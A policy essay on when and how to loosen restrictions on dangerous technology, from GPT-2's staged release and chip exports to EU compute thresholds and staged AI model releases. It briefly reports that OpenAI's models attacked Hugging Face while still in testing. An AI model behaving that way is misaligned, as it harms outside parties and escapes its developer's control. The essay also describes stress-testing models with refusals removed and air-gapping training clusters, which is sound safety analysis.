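OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions. It said that people might use the largest version to produce misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam and phishing. OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Commey calls this staged release the standard example of using time as a policy instrument.

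No law required any of this, and OpenAI had no written threshold that the larger versions exceeded. It used the nine months to gather evidence by giving researchers at several universities early access, and reported the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) and in its announcement of the final release.

Much of what OpenAI learned was worrying. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremist groups could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the largest model about 95% of the time, which OpenAI said was too low for a detector to work alone. For example, if GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of a million posts, and the detector was right 95% of the time about both human and machine text, it would catch 9,500 of the machine-written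 posts but also wrongly flag 49,500 that people had written.

Two other findings favoured release. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse of the smaller versions. And when researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated news stories out of ten, the largest version scored only slightly higher than the one already public:

| Version | Credibility score |
|---|---|
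| **355 million parameters** | 6.07 |
| **774 million parameters** | 6.72 |
| **1.5 billion parameters** | 6.91 |

OpenAI said the small difference made it more inclined to publish. This is an argument from marginal risk, so it depends on the baseline. The full model added 0.19 points over the August version and 0.84 over the May version.

Substitutes had also begun to appear. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size, which they said had cost about $50,000 in computing. By November, a determined amateur could already download a model comparable to the one OpenAI was withholding.

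Many researchers criticised the delay, saying that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to attract publicity and had kept the model from academics who could have studied its flaws. OpenAI's stated worry was cheap and convincing fake text, but GPT-2 often became incoherent within a page, and such misuse became practical with later, better models. So although the absence of any known disaster seems to support the critics, the case is weak evidence on whether a similar delay would be worthwhile for a model that could do what its developer fears.

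OpenAI could have stopped the staged release after any step, but it couldn't have withdrawn a version once it had published the weights. It used what it learned from each smaller model to decide whether to release the next, which works only if the larger model's dangers already appear in the smaller one. The absence of misuse of a 774-million-parameter model is weak evidence about a larger model that can do something new.

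### Advanced chips for China, 2026

Since October 2022 the US has required a licence to sell its most powerful AI chips to China, and officials' default was to refuse one. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed this for some chips, and officials now judge each application for them on its merits. The new rule covers Nvidia's H200, the company's best chip in 2024, but not its newer Blackwell chips.

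The rule loosened the restriction without changing the performance level at which a chip needs a licence. An H200 still needs one, but an application is now more likely to be approved. The rule also requires that an independent laboratory in the US test the chips, that shipments of a chip to China not exceed half the volume sold to US customers, and that the buyer have procedures to prevent military use.

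Supporters of the change argued that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei, and that sales would pay for American research and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Opponents replied that Huawei couldn't make enough comparable chips, so the exports would add to China's computing power instead of replacing a domestic supply. The supercomputer decisions involved the same dispute over substitutes, and there too the announcement came before the rules. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow the sales, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government, and the Commerce Department published its conditions about five weeks later.

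The policy is easy to reverse. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier rules, and in July it allowed sales again. But each reversal affects only future shipments. Nvidia has said its chips contain no kill switch, so neither the company nor the government can turn off an H200 in a Chinese data centre. They can refuse to supply spare parts, technical support and new software, which would make a large cluster harder to run but would not shut it down.

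Chips are still easier to contain than model weights because nobody can download a copy of one. If the government mistakenly lets companies ship 100,000 chips to China, only those 100,000 end up there. Chips also wear out and fall behind newer ones, and the government can count them, at least until a buyer resells or moves them.

Models trained on the chips may last longer. An H200 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 100,000 of them running at 40% of that speed would carry out 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. If the US changed its mind a year after delivery, the owner could already have trained a dozen models of that size and published their weights. The US could then partly reverse the loosening of hardware controls, but it could not undo the release of the weights.

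It is too early to say what the January rule has done. Its effect also depends on China, since a US licence doesn't oblige anyone to buy. Reuters reported in the week of the rule that Chinese authorities had told customs agents not to let the H200 in. The US has since tightened its controls on renting computing power to Chinese companies, which is another route to the same capability. Later attempts to measure the rule's effect will have to separate it from these other changes.

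### The EU's 10^25 line

Unlike the other thresholds, the EU's hasn't changed. The Commission can change it by a delegated act, a measure it writes itself under powers in an existing law, though the European Parliament or the member states can block the act. The AI Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might require a change.

The number of models above the threshold has grown. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that might have. The list ends around the middle of 2025, so today's total must be higher. It counts each training run once, however many variants the developer made from it. Many of the entries are rough estimates because developers often don't disclose how much computation they used, and Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 as high-precision. It inferred the computation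 for many of the others from test results. When Epoch AI checked this method against known cases, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate for 25 of the 33 models on the list. Only two of these, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26, so raising the line to that level would remove the other 23 from the class, including GPT-4 and both models from the French company Mistral.

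France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). That burden is real, but it isn't evidence that the companies' models are safe. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and is clearly concerned about AI risk, also supported a revision, together with a mechanism for rebutting the classification. The Act already lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but Erben and colleagues point out that this may be difficult when the provider has to notify the Commission, because the model doesn't exist yet.

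Their study, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre published without endorsing its conclusions, is the most detailed evidence the Commission has on updating the threshold. They recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of tracking a fixed level of capability. They suggest reviewing it twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. An authority that reviews every six months would have to allow for training compute doubling between reviews.

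Erben and colleagues also considered a threshold that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. In 2025, that would have put the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, based on an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3, the largest run. The Commission would not have to debate the threshold every six months. But Erben and colleagues warn that developers couldn't plan for it, and that a leading company could influence it by choosing what to disclose. Developers would also be freed from their duties for a model once larger training runs pushed the threshold above it, however dangerous the model was.

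A single tenfold increase in the compute threshold would offset only about a year and a half of growth in training compute at the recent rate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly projects that about 30 notable models will be above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to the number that were above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025.

| Notable models above 10^26 FLOP | By 2027 | By 2030 |
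|---|---|---|
| **Conservative scenario** | About 10 | 61 |
| **Median scenario** | About 30 | 235 |
| **Aggressive scenario** | About 80 | 528 |

The range is wide because nobody knows whether investment will keep growing. In the conservative scenario, it levels off once companies have finished the data centres they are already building. In the aggressive one, a single cluster costs about $1 trillion by 2030. Forecasts for the current threshold are just as uncertain. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues' projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. The Commission can't easily estimate its staffing needs from these figures, which matters because its limited capacity is one of the main reasons for raising the threshold.

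The Commission has considered whether to change the compute threshold for well over a year. It planned to brief member states at a meeting in September 2025, and preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider effort to simplify digital law. In February 2026, its priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note. The criteria for designating systemic-risk models by other means were listed as a low priority in the same note. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update in April, and no delegated act changing the threshold appears to have followed by December 2026.

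The Commission has therefore avoided the mistake of the supercomputer decisions, which was to act on an industry forecast, but it may have kept its threshold unchanged for too long. In its defence, it gained the power to evaluate models only in August 2026. Erben and colleagues say the threshold should rise if evaluations consistently find little risk in the models it covers, and a few months of enforcement can hardly have produced such a record.

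If the Commission raised the threshold and regretted it, lowering it again would restore the duties of a provider that hosts its model. If a developer had published a model's weights in the meantime, the Commission could still demand an evaluation and incident reports, but the evaluation would come too late to influence the decision to publish, the only decision it could have affected.

### How much five cases can support

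Nobody has fully evaluated any of these decisions after the fact. GAO came closest, but it examined whether the government had justified each increase, not what foreign buyers did with the computers. OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 while it was still deciding how much to publish, and had less reason to look once it had published everything.

Harm from loosening a restriction too early is also much harder to see than harm from keeping it too long. In 2015, anyone with a fast connection could scan the web for export-grade keys, and the researchers who found them had good reason to publish. But any laboratory that designed a better missile on an American computer in 2001 would have wanted to keep it secret. Historians who relied only on public evidence would find the harm from restriction and miss much of the harm from relaxing it, regardless of which was larger.

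The lack of a visible disaster is also weak evidence because the record is so short. Four of the five limits moved, and four cases are too few to distinguish a safe practice from a fairly dangerous one. If each move had carried a 50% chance of serious harm, all four would still have turned out well about 6% of the time. If the chance had been 20% each, all four would have turned out well 41% of the time. In addition, none of the four technologies could have started an epidemic.

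The cases are better evidence about how people decide. In the supercomputer and chip decisions, officials argued mainly about what foreign buyers could get elsewhere and gave far less attention to what the buyers might do with the product. GAO could show that this was a mistake without knowing whether any harm resulted, because the law had required the government to answer both questions. The encryption committee did weigh both, and its recommendations still look sound. The cases show that a government can skip the harder question of what buyers might do, even when the law requires an answer, and can skip it again a year after its own auditors point out the omission. They are only a handful of decisions, selected because they resemble the AI case and left good records, so they can't show how often governments skip that question.

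## How should a rule for loosening a threshold be written?

US law required the president to report on what foreign buyers might do with faster computers, but the export limit was raised twice without a proper answer to that question. A better rule would keep the old limit in force until the question is properly answered. It would also have developers take the steps they can reverse before the one they can't, so that less depends on the answer.

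### Reversible steps first

A developer can begin by letting a few vetted users send requests to a hosted model, then open the service to everyone while monitoring use, and publish the weights last. It can reverse either of the first two steps, but not publication.

We can calculate the value of this order using the earlier example, in which the capability has a 20% chance of being dangerous (p = 0.2) and the spread of a dangerous model causes a loss of 200 (L = 200). Suppose the developer offers general hosted access for a year while testers keep working, and everyone knows by the end of the year whether the capability is dangerous. The service brings the usual first-year benefit of 10. If the model is unsafe, misuse during the year does harm of 20, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4. The developer then withdraws the model if it is unsafe or publishes it if it is safe, so the later years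 are worth 40, the same as after a year of waiting.

Vetted access brings less benefit and less harm. Suppose the benefit is 4 and the harm from an unsafe model is 2, with an expected loss of 0.4.

| | First year | Later years | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish the weights now** | 10 | 40 − 40 | 10 |
| **Wait a year** | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| **Vetted users for a year** | 4 − 0.4 | 40 | 43.6 |
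| **General hosted access for a year** | 10 − 4 | 40 | 46 |

The figure for publishing ignores harm in the first year, as the original example did. Including it would lower the 10 to 6.

Hosted access looks best, but only if the developer can withdraw the model. During the year, a thief might copy the weights or a rival might distil the model. If the model is unsafe, such permanent spread causes the loss of 200 anyway, so the authority should subtract 0.2 × 200 × e, or 40e, where e is the probability of that spread. General hosted access is then worth 46 − 40e, which is better than waiting only if e is below 15%.

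Vetted access is useful when e is too high for general access. If giving access to a small group of known users carries a 1% chance of permanent spread, vetted access is worth 43.2, which is more than general access is worth once its own chance of spread exceeds 7%. A developer with weak security should therefore start with vetted users, or wait.

A year without incidents on a monitored server may show only that the monitoring works, and the developer loses that monitoring when it publishes the weights. So before the weights are published, testers also need results from a version of the model with its refusals removed, retrained by people trying to make it dangerous.

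Some harm is also too severe to risk for a year. With these figures, hosting is worse than waiting if an unsafe model would do harm of more than 50 in the first year, even if the model could not be stolen. A model that might help someone start an epidemic could easily exceed that. Its developer would need safeguards strong enough to reduce the expected harm before opening the service to the public, and until then should admit only users who work on defences.

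Smaller developers complain that a rule requiring a hosted stage favours large companies, since a university group may have no servers for millions of users and nobody to monitor them. The authority can limit this unfairness by requiring the stages only for the most capable models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a US-led standards body that would treat open and closed models alike but exempt less advanced models developed by startups and universities, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*.

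### Mythos Preview, Astra and Argon

The leading US developers already release some models in stages. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which has unusually strong hacking abilities, and gave it only to selected organisations. El Colombiano's *¿Miedo por la IA?* reports that Anthropic was still restricting the model to a small number of trusted organisations at the end of September. In the meantime, Anthropic widened access to similar technology by releasing Fable 5, a later model with more safeguards, to the public.

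OpenAI restricted some functions of a model while releasing the rest. In August it announced that it could not rule out that the model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model's hacking abilities before release. OpenAI confirmed the classification in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. It began releasing Astra two days later but limited the most powerful cyber functions to a small group of testers.

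On 5 November, OpenAI then released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to selected customers of Daybreak Red, a programme for authorised security work. It planned to admit all approved customers over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. On the same day, it opened an older and less capable model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to everyone in the programme. OpenAI thus widens access to each model when it releases a stronger one to the smallest group.

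OpenAI's own figures suggest that a restricted stage can be useful. Its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity. The model also helped them write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI reported 304 critical findings to the people who maintain Linux, along with proposed fixes.

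Completing these repairs would be a better condition for the next step than waiting a set number of weeks. A rule could hold back wider access until maintainers have fixed the critical flaws and most users have installed the fixes. But a few volunteers with a long list of repairs could then delay a useful model for everyone. The authority could address this by requiring the developer to pay for some of the work.

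Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. It withheld the model from the public for the time being and planned to collect comments from testers first (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). It also voluntarily gave the US government early access.

Staging should arguably begin before any customer sees a model, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out separate stages for research, use by employees and release to the public, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. During training, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, it now cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

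### Separate standards for loosening and tightening

A rule with a single threshold restricts a model when its estimated danger is above a certain level and lifts the restrictions when the estimate falls below it. The estimate will change as test results and incident reports come in. If it hovers around the threshold, access will open and close repeatedly, and nobody will be able to plan.

Avinash Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) explains why a sensible decision-maker would use two standards. Dixit considers a firm that can open or close a business while the price of its product moves unpredictably. For example, a mining firm might spend €100 to produce a tonne of ore and have to invest €200 for each tonne of yearly output. At 5% interest, the investment costs €10 a tonne, so a firm using a simple calculation would open the mine when the price is above €110 and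 close it when the price is below €100.

Dixit shows that uncertainty moves these trigger points apart. At €111 the owner may do better to wait, because the price could fall back after she has sunk the money. At €99 the owner of a working mine may do better to accept a small loss, because the price could recover and reopening would mean investing again. Between the two triggers, a mine stays as it is, whether open or closed. The gap is substantial even if the sunk costs are small.

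Loosening a threshold is like opening the mine, because the authority gives up something it cannot recover, in this case its control over the capability. Take the earlier hosted model, which brings 10 a year, does damage of 40 a year if it is harmful, and is worth using for a year if the chance of harm is below 25%. Suppose opening the service costs 2, for example to set up monitoring, and closing it also costs 2, because customers have to rebuild their products. Looking only a year ahead, the authority should open the service if the chance of harm is below 20% and close it if the chance is above 30%. Between those two values, it should leave the service open or closed, whichever it already is.

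Dixit's result doesn't always favour caution, since it is also a reason to leave an open service open. The gap between the standards for opening and closing should depend on what can't be recovered after each change. Anthropic cut off Fable 5 within hours and restored it in under three weeks, so closing a hosted service does fairly little lasting harm, and an authority should be willing to do it on moderate evidence. A developer that publishes weights loses all control over them and can't withdraw them if later evidence shows they are dangerous, so the standard for publishing has to be stricter from the start.

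If tightening a threshold takes moderate evidence and loosening it takes strong evidence, unnecessary restrictions may pile up. Suppose that each year an authority has a 10% chance of wrongly restricting a safe hosted model if it is unrestricted, and a 25% chance of correcting the mistake if it is restricted. Over a long period, the model will be unnecessarily restricted 0.10/(0.10 + 0.25), or about 29%, of the time. If the chance of correcting the mistake were 75% each year, the figure would fall to about 12%. An authority that makes tightening easy therefore has a particular duty to check whether its restrictions are still necessary.

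### A margin for abilities that appear later

People will find better ways to use a model after the authority has tested it. To allow for this, testers under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) use the model's most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses. They should also retrain the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. Even then, the framework treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in practice.

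The passage doesn't specify how much to add to the lower bound. One way to estimate this is to retest old models with new techniques and measure how quickly their scores rise. Suppose a score of 70 on some test marks a dangerous capability, and new techniques have raised old models' scores by about 5 points a year. For hosted access with a yearly review, the limit should be 65, because the authority can act again before the model gains more than 5 points. If attackers might use published weights for four years, the limit for publication should be 50.

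A margin of 20 points will hold back some models that would never have become dangerous. Scores may also level off, and a straight line through the scores of a few old models is a crude forecast. But the method gives developers a way to argue for loosening. If retests show that old models have stopped improving, the authority can shrink the margin without guessing about the danger itself.

Google DeepMind also leaves a margin. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it applies safety and security measures before a model reaches the "critical capability levels" defined in its framework. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. Developers should keep the same margin when they remove a safeguard.

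### Review dates and events that reopen a decision

A fixed review date makes the authority reconsider a restriction even if nobody complains. Hassabis has proposed a body that would update its evaluations every quarter. Developers would at first share models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.

A yearly review is probably too slow for the most advanced models. Open models have been matching closed ones within about four to seven months, so another developer may already have published the capability by the time of the review. But Anthropic found that testing every three months left too little time for thorough tests. An authority could instead check briefly each quarter whether substitutes, defences or testing methods have changed, and repeat the full tests only if something important has.

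Some events should reopen a decision at once, without waiting for the next scheduled review. These include theft of a restricted model's weights, a new method of removing safeguards, a serious incident, and favorable changes such as a law that requires every supplier to screen orders for dangerous DNA. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment when there is a significant change in how people can use an existing model and the old reports no longer fit. Releasing the weights is one of its examples. A developer following this rule couldn't treat approval for hosted access as approval for publishing the weights.

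Developers may disagree about whether an event is serious enough, and they have an interest in deciding that it isn't. Naming the events in advance would reduce these disputes, and allowing outside researchers to request a review would make it harder to ignore an inconvenient event. The authority would need to reject frivolous requests quickly, or rivals could use them to delay each other's products.

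### Automatic return to the stricter rule

An authority can also loosen a threshold for a limited time. For example, it might allow general access to a hosted model for a year, after which only vetted users have access unless the authority renews the permission. The developer then has to produce the evidence for renewal on time, and officials don't have to make the unpopular decision to withdraw a product that many people use.

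Automatic expiry is valuable only if the potential harm is large enough. Suppose the year ends before the authority has finished its review, and there is still a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. If an unsafe model does harm of 20 a year, another year of access is worth 10 − 4 = 6, leaving aside theft, and an automatic return would lose that value. If it does harm of 100 a year, another year is worth 10 − 20 = −10, and the automatic return prevents a loss. Automatic expiry therefore suits capabilities that could cause severe harm. For others, it is better to continue access unless a specified event occurs.

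Businesses will also be reluctant to build on a model that may disappear on a fixed date. A hospital that used it to find security flaws could be exposed to attack if access ended overnight. A notice period would help, and so would letting established users with a good record keep access as vetted customers.

None of this works for published weights, since people would keep their copies. If a rule for publication contains an expiry clause, officials may think they are taking less risk than they are.

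### What existing rules provide

OpenAI's framework is unusually explicit about when OpenAI may loosen its safeguards in response to a rival. If another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires. It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done so. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and provide information to support this claim.

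Fortune (2025) reports that the clause attracted criticism, but its conditions are stricter than that may suggest. If two developers both followed it, they couldn't keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because neither could go below the other. But a careless third developer could still make it possible for both to weaken their safeguards a great deal. If the third developer's safeguards blocked half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet the last condition by blocking slightly more than half, and only its own judgement about overall risk would stop it from doing so.

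The clause also doesn't distinguish between a rival's hosted model and published weights, although only the weights are a permanent substitute. The rival might withdraw its hosted model or improve its safeguards a month later, and the clause has no provision for restoring OpenAI's safeguards if that happens. Adding one would be simple, since most of OpenAI's safeguards apply to hosted models.

Elsewhere, OpenAI's framework uses a fixed baseline. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did, so later models from other developers don't change the comparison. Among other criteria, OpenAI tracks a capability only if its severe harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy, so irreversibility already helps determine what the framework covers.

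OpenAI was less prepared for its highest level. The 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. By August 2026, Astra was already close. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was by then rewriting the framework. OpenAI therefore had to decide what a Critical model required while it had such a model to release, when a weak standard would be most tempting. An authority should write the conditions for each level before any model reaches it.

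Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024 and the fourth, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in April 2026. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, says the latest version is an improvement, partly because of the tracked levels. But it calls the new section on governance thin and says the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. Frequent revision helps a rule keep up with the technology, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a change improved the rule or only made it more convenient for the company.

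California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and describe what would cause them to update it. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Critics can then examine the justification, but the change may already have taken effect. For a decision to publish a model's weights, the justification should come before the release, because the release cannot be undone.

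The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large developer as one that builds such models and has annual revenue above $500 million. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It has to consider similar thresholds elsewhere, the views of industry, academics and the open-source community, and whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them.

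The department only makes recommendations, so the state legislature has to pass any change. This makes hasty loosening less likely than under the EU's system, where the Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act, but it could also keep an outdated definition in force for years. The bigger problem is that the department's task is to keep the definitions focused on models at the frontier of AI development. As with the EU's standard, a model could fall out of the definition merely because others have overtaken it. The legislature could fix this by also requiring the department to report on what the models it proposes to exempt could help people do.

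### Who should have to prove what?

These provisions leave open what happens if nobody can show whether a model is dangerous. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) would make openness depend on demonstrated safety. They expect most models to remain open. A model above a defined safety threshold could still be shared with researchers who have verified credentials, as some medical databases are. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them a copy of its weights.

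Verified downloads are riskier than they sound, as the leak of Meta's first Llama model showed. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one of 16 recipients leaks them is just under 15%, the most that the worked example allows for hosted access. Sixteen laboratories would also bring less benefit than a public service, so fewer than 16 would be acceptable. Verified downloads should therefore come late, after general hosted access, while sandboxes can come much earlier.

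AI Frontiers argues instead that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to restrict a model, partly because risk depends on confidence in the estimates as well as on the probability and size of the harm. It also argues that limits on speech, electricity or the web would be unacceptable without specific evidence, and that most arguments for restricting the best open models are speculative.

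Low confidence doesn't make a risk small, however. Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of danger at 1% and another at 39%, and the authority finds them equally believable. The average is 20%, so every expected value in the worked example stays the same. The disagreement may even be a reason to wait, if a year of testing could show which group is right. AI Frontiers' argument is stronger when testers have no realistic way to settle the question, because delay then brings no new information.

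Conversely, Özcan and colleagues argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far doesn't show that open models are safe, because capabilities are advancing quickly. They are right, but their argument can't be a complete standard either, because a developer could never satisfy someone who accepts neither good test results nor a clean record as evidence.

The option-value calculation suggests that the burden of proof should depend on the step. Suppose that hosted access carries a 5% chance of permanent spread. An unsafe model then causes expected harm of 20 + 0.05 × 200 = 30, so opening the service is better than waiting if p, the probability that the model is unsafe, is below 10/30, or about 33%. For most hosted models, then, AI Frontiers is right to put the burden on those who want to keep the model from the public. They should have to show that the danger is fairly likely, or that the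 first-year harm could be far worse than 20.

Publication has to meet a much stricter standard, because the developer could try hosted access first. Suppose that publishing the weights now would bring a further benefit of 3 in the first year, from people who need to run the model on their own machines. If the model is unsafe, publication makes the loss of 200 certain, while hosting carries a 5% chance of it, so publication adds 190 to the expected loss. Publication is then better only if p is below 3/190, or about 1.6%, compared with 5% when the only alternative was to wait. At this step the developer should carry the burden, as Özcan and colleagues propose.

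If others are likely to publish an equivalent model soon, publication adds less danger, so the capability limit rises. But a developer who relies on this argument should have to produce evidence about a specific equivalent model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, criticise OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss partly because OpenAI compared the model with others already available, a baseline that keeps changing. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable tests.

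A developer could meet the burden of proof with what the UK's AI Security Institute calls a safety case, a structured argument that links specific claims about a system to the evidence for them. An independent body would judge whether the remaining chance of danger was below the limit, so the developer wouldn't have to prove that the model is harmless. Özcan and colleagues point to the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly assesses how advances in chemistry affect the treaty.

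Some models may never pass, and Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world might then have no access to them. An authority that refuses publication should at the same time require the developer to offer researchers a sandbox.
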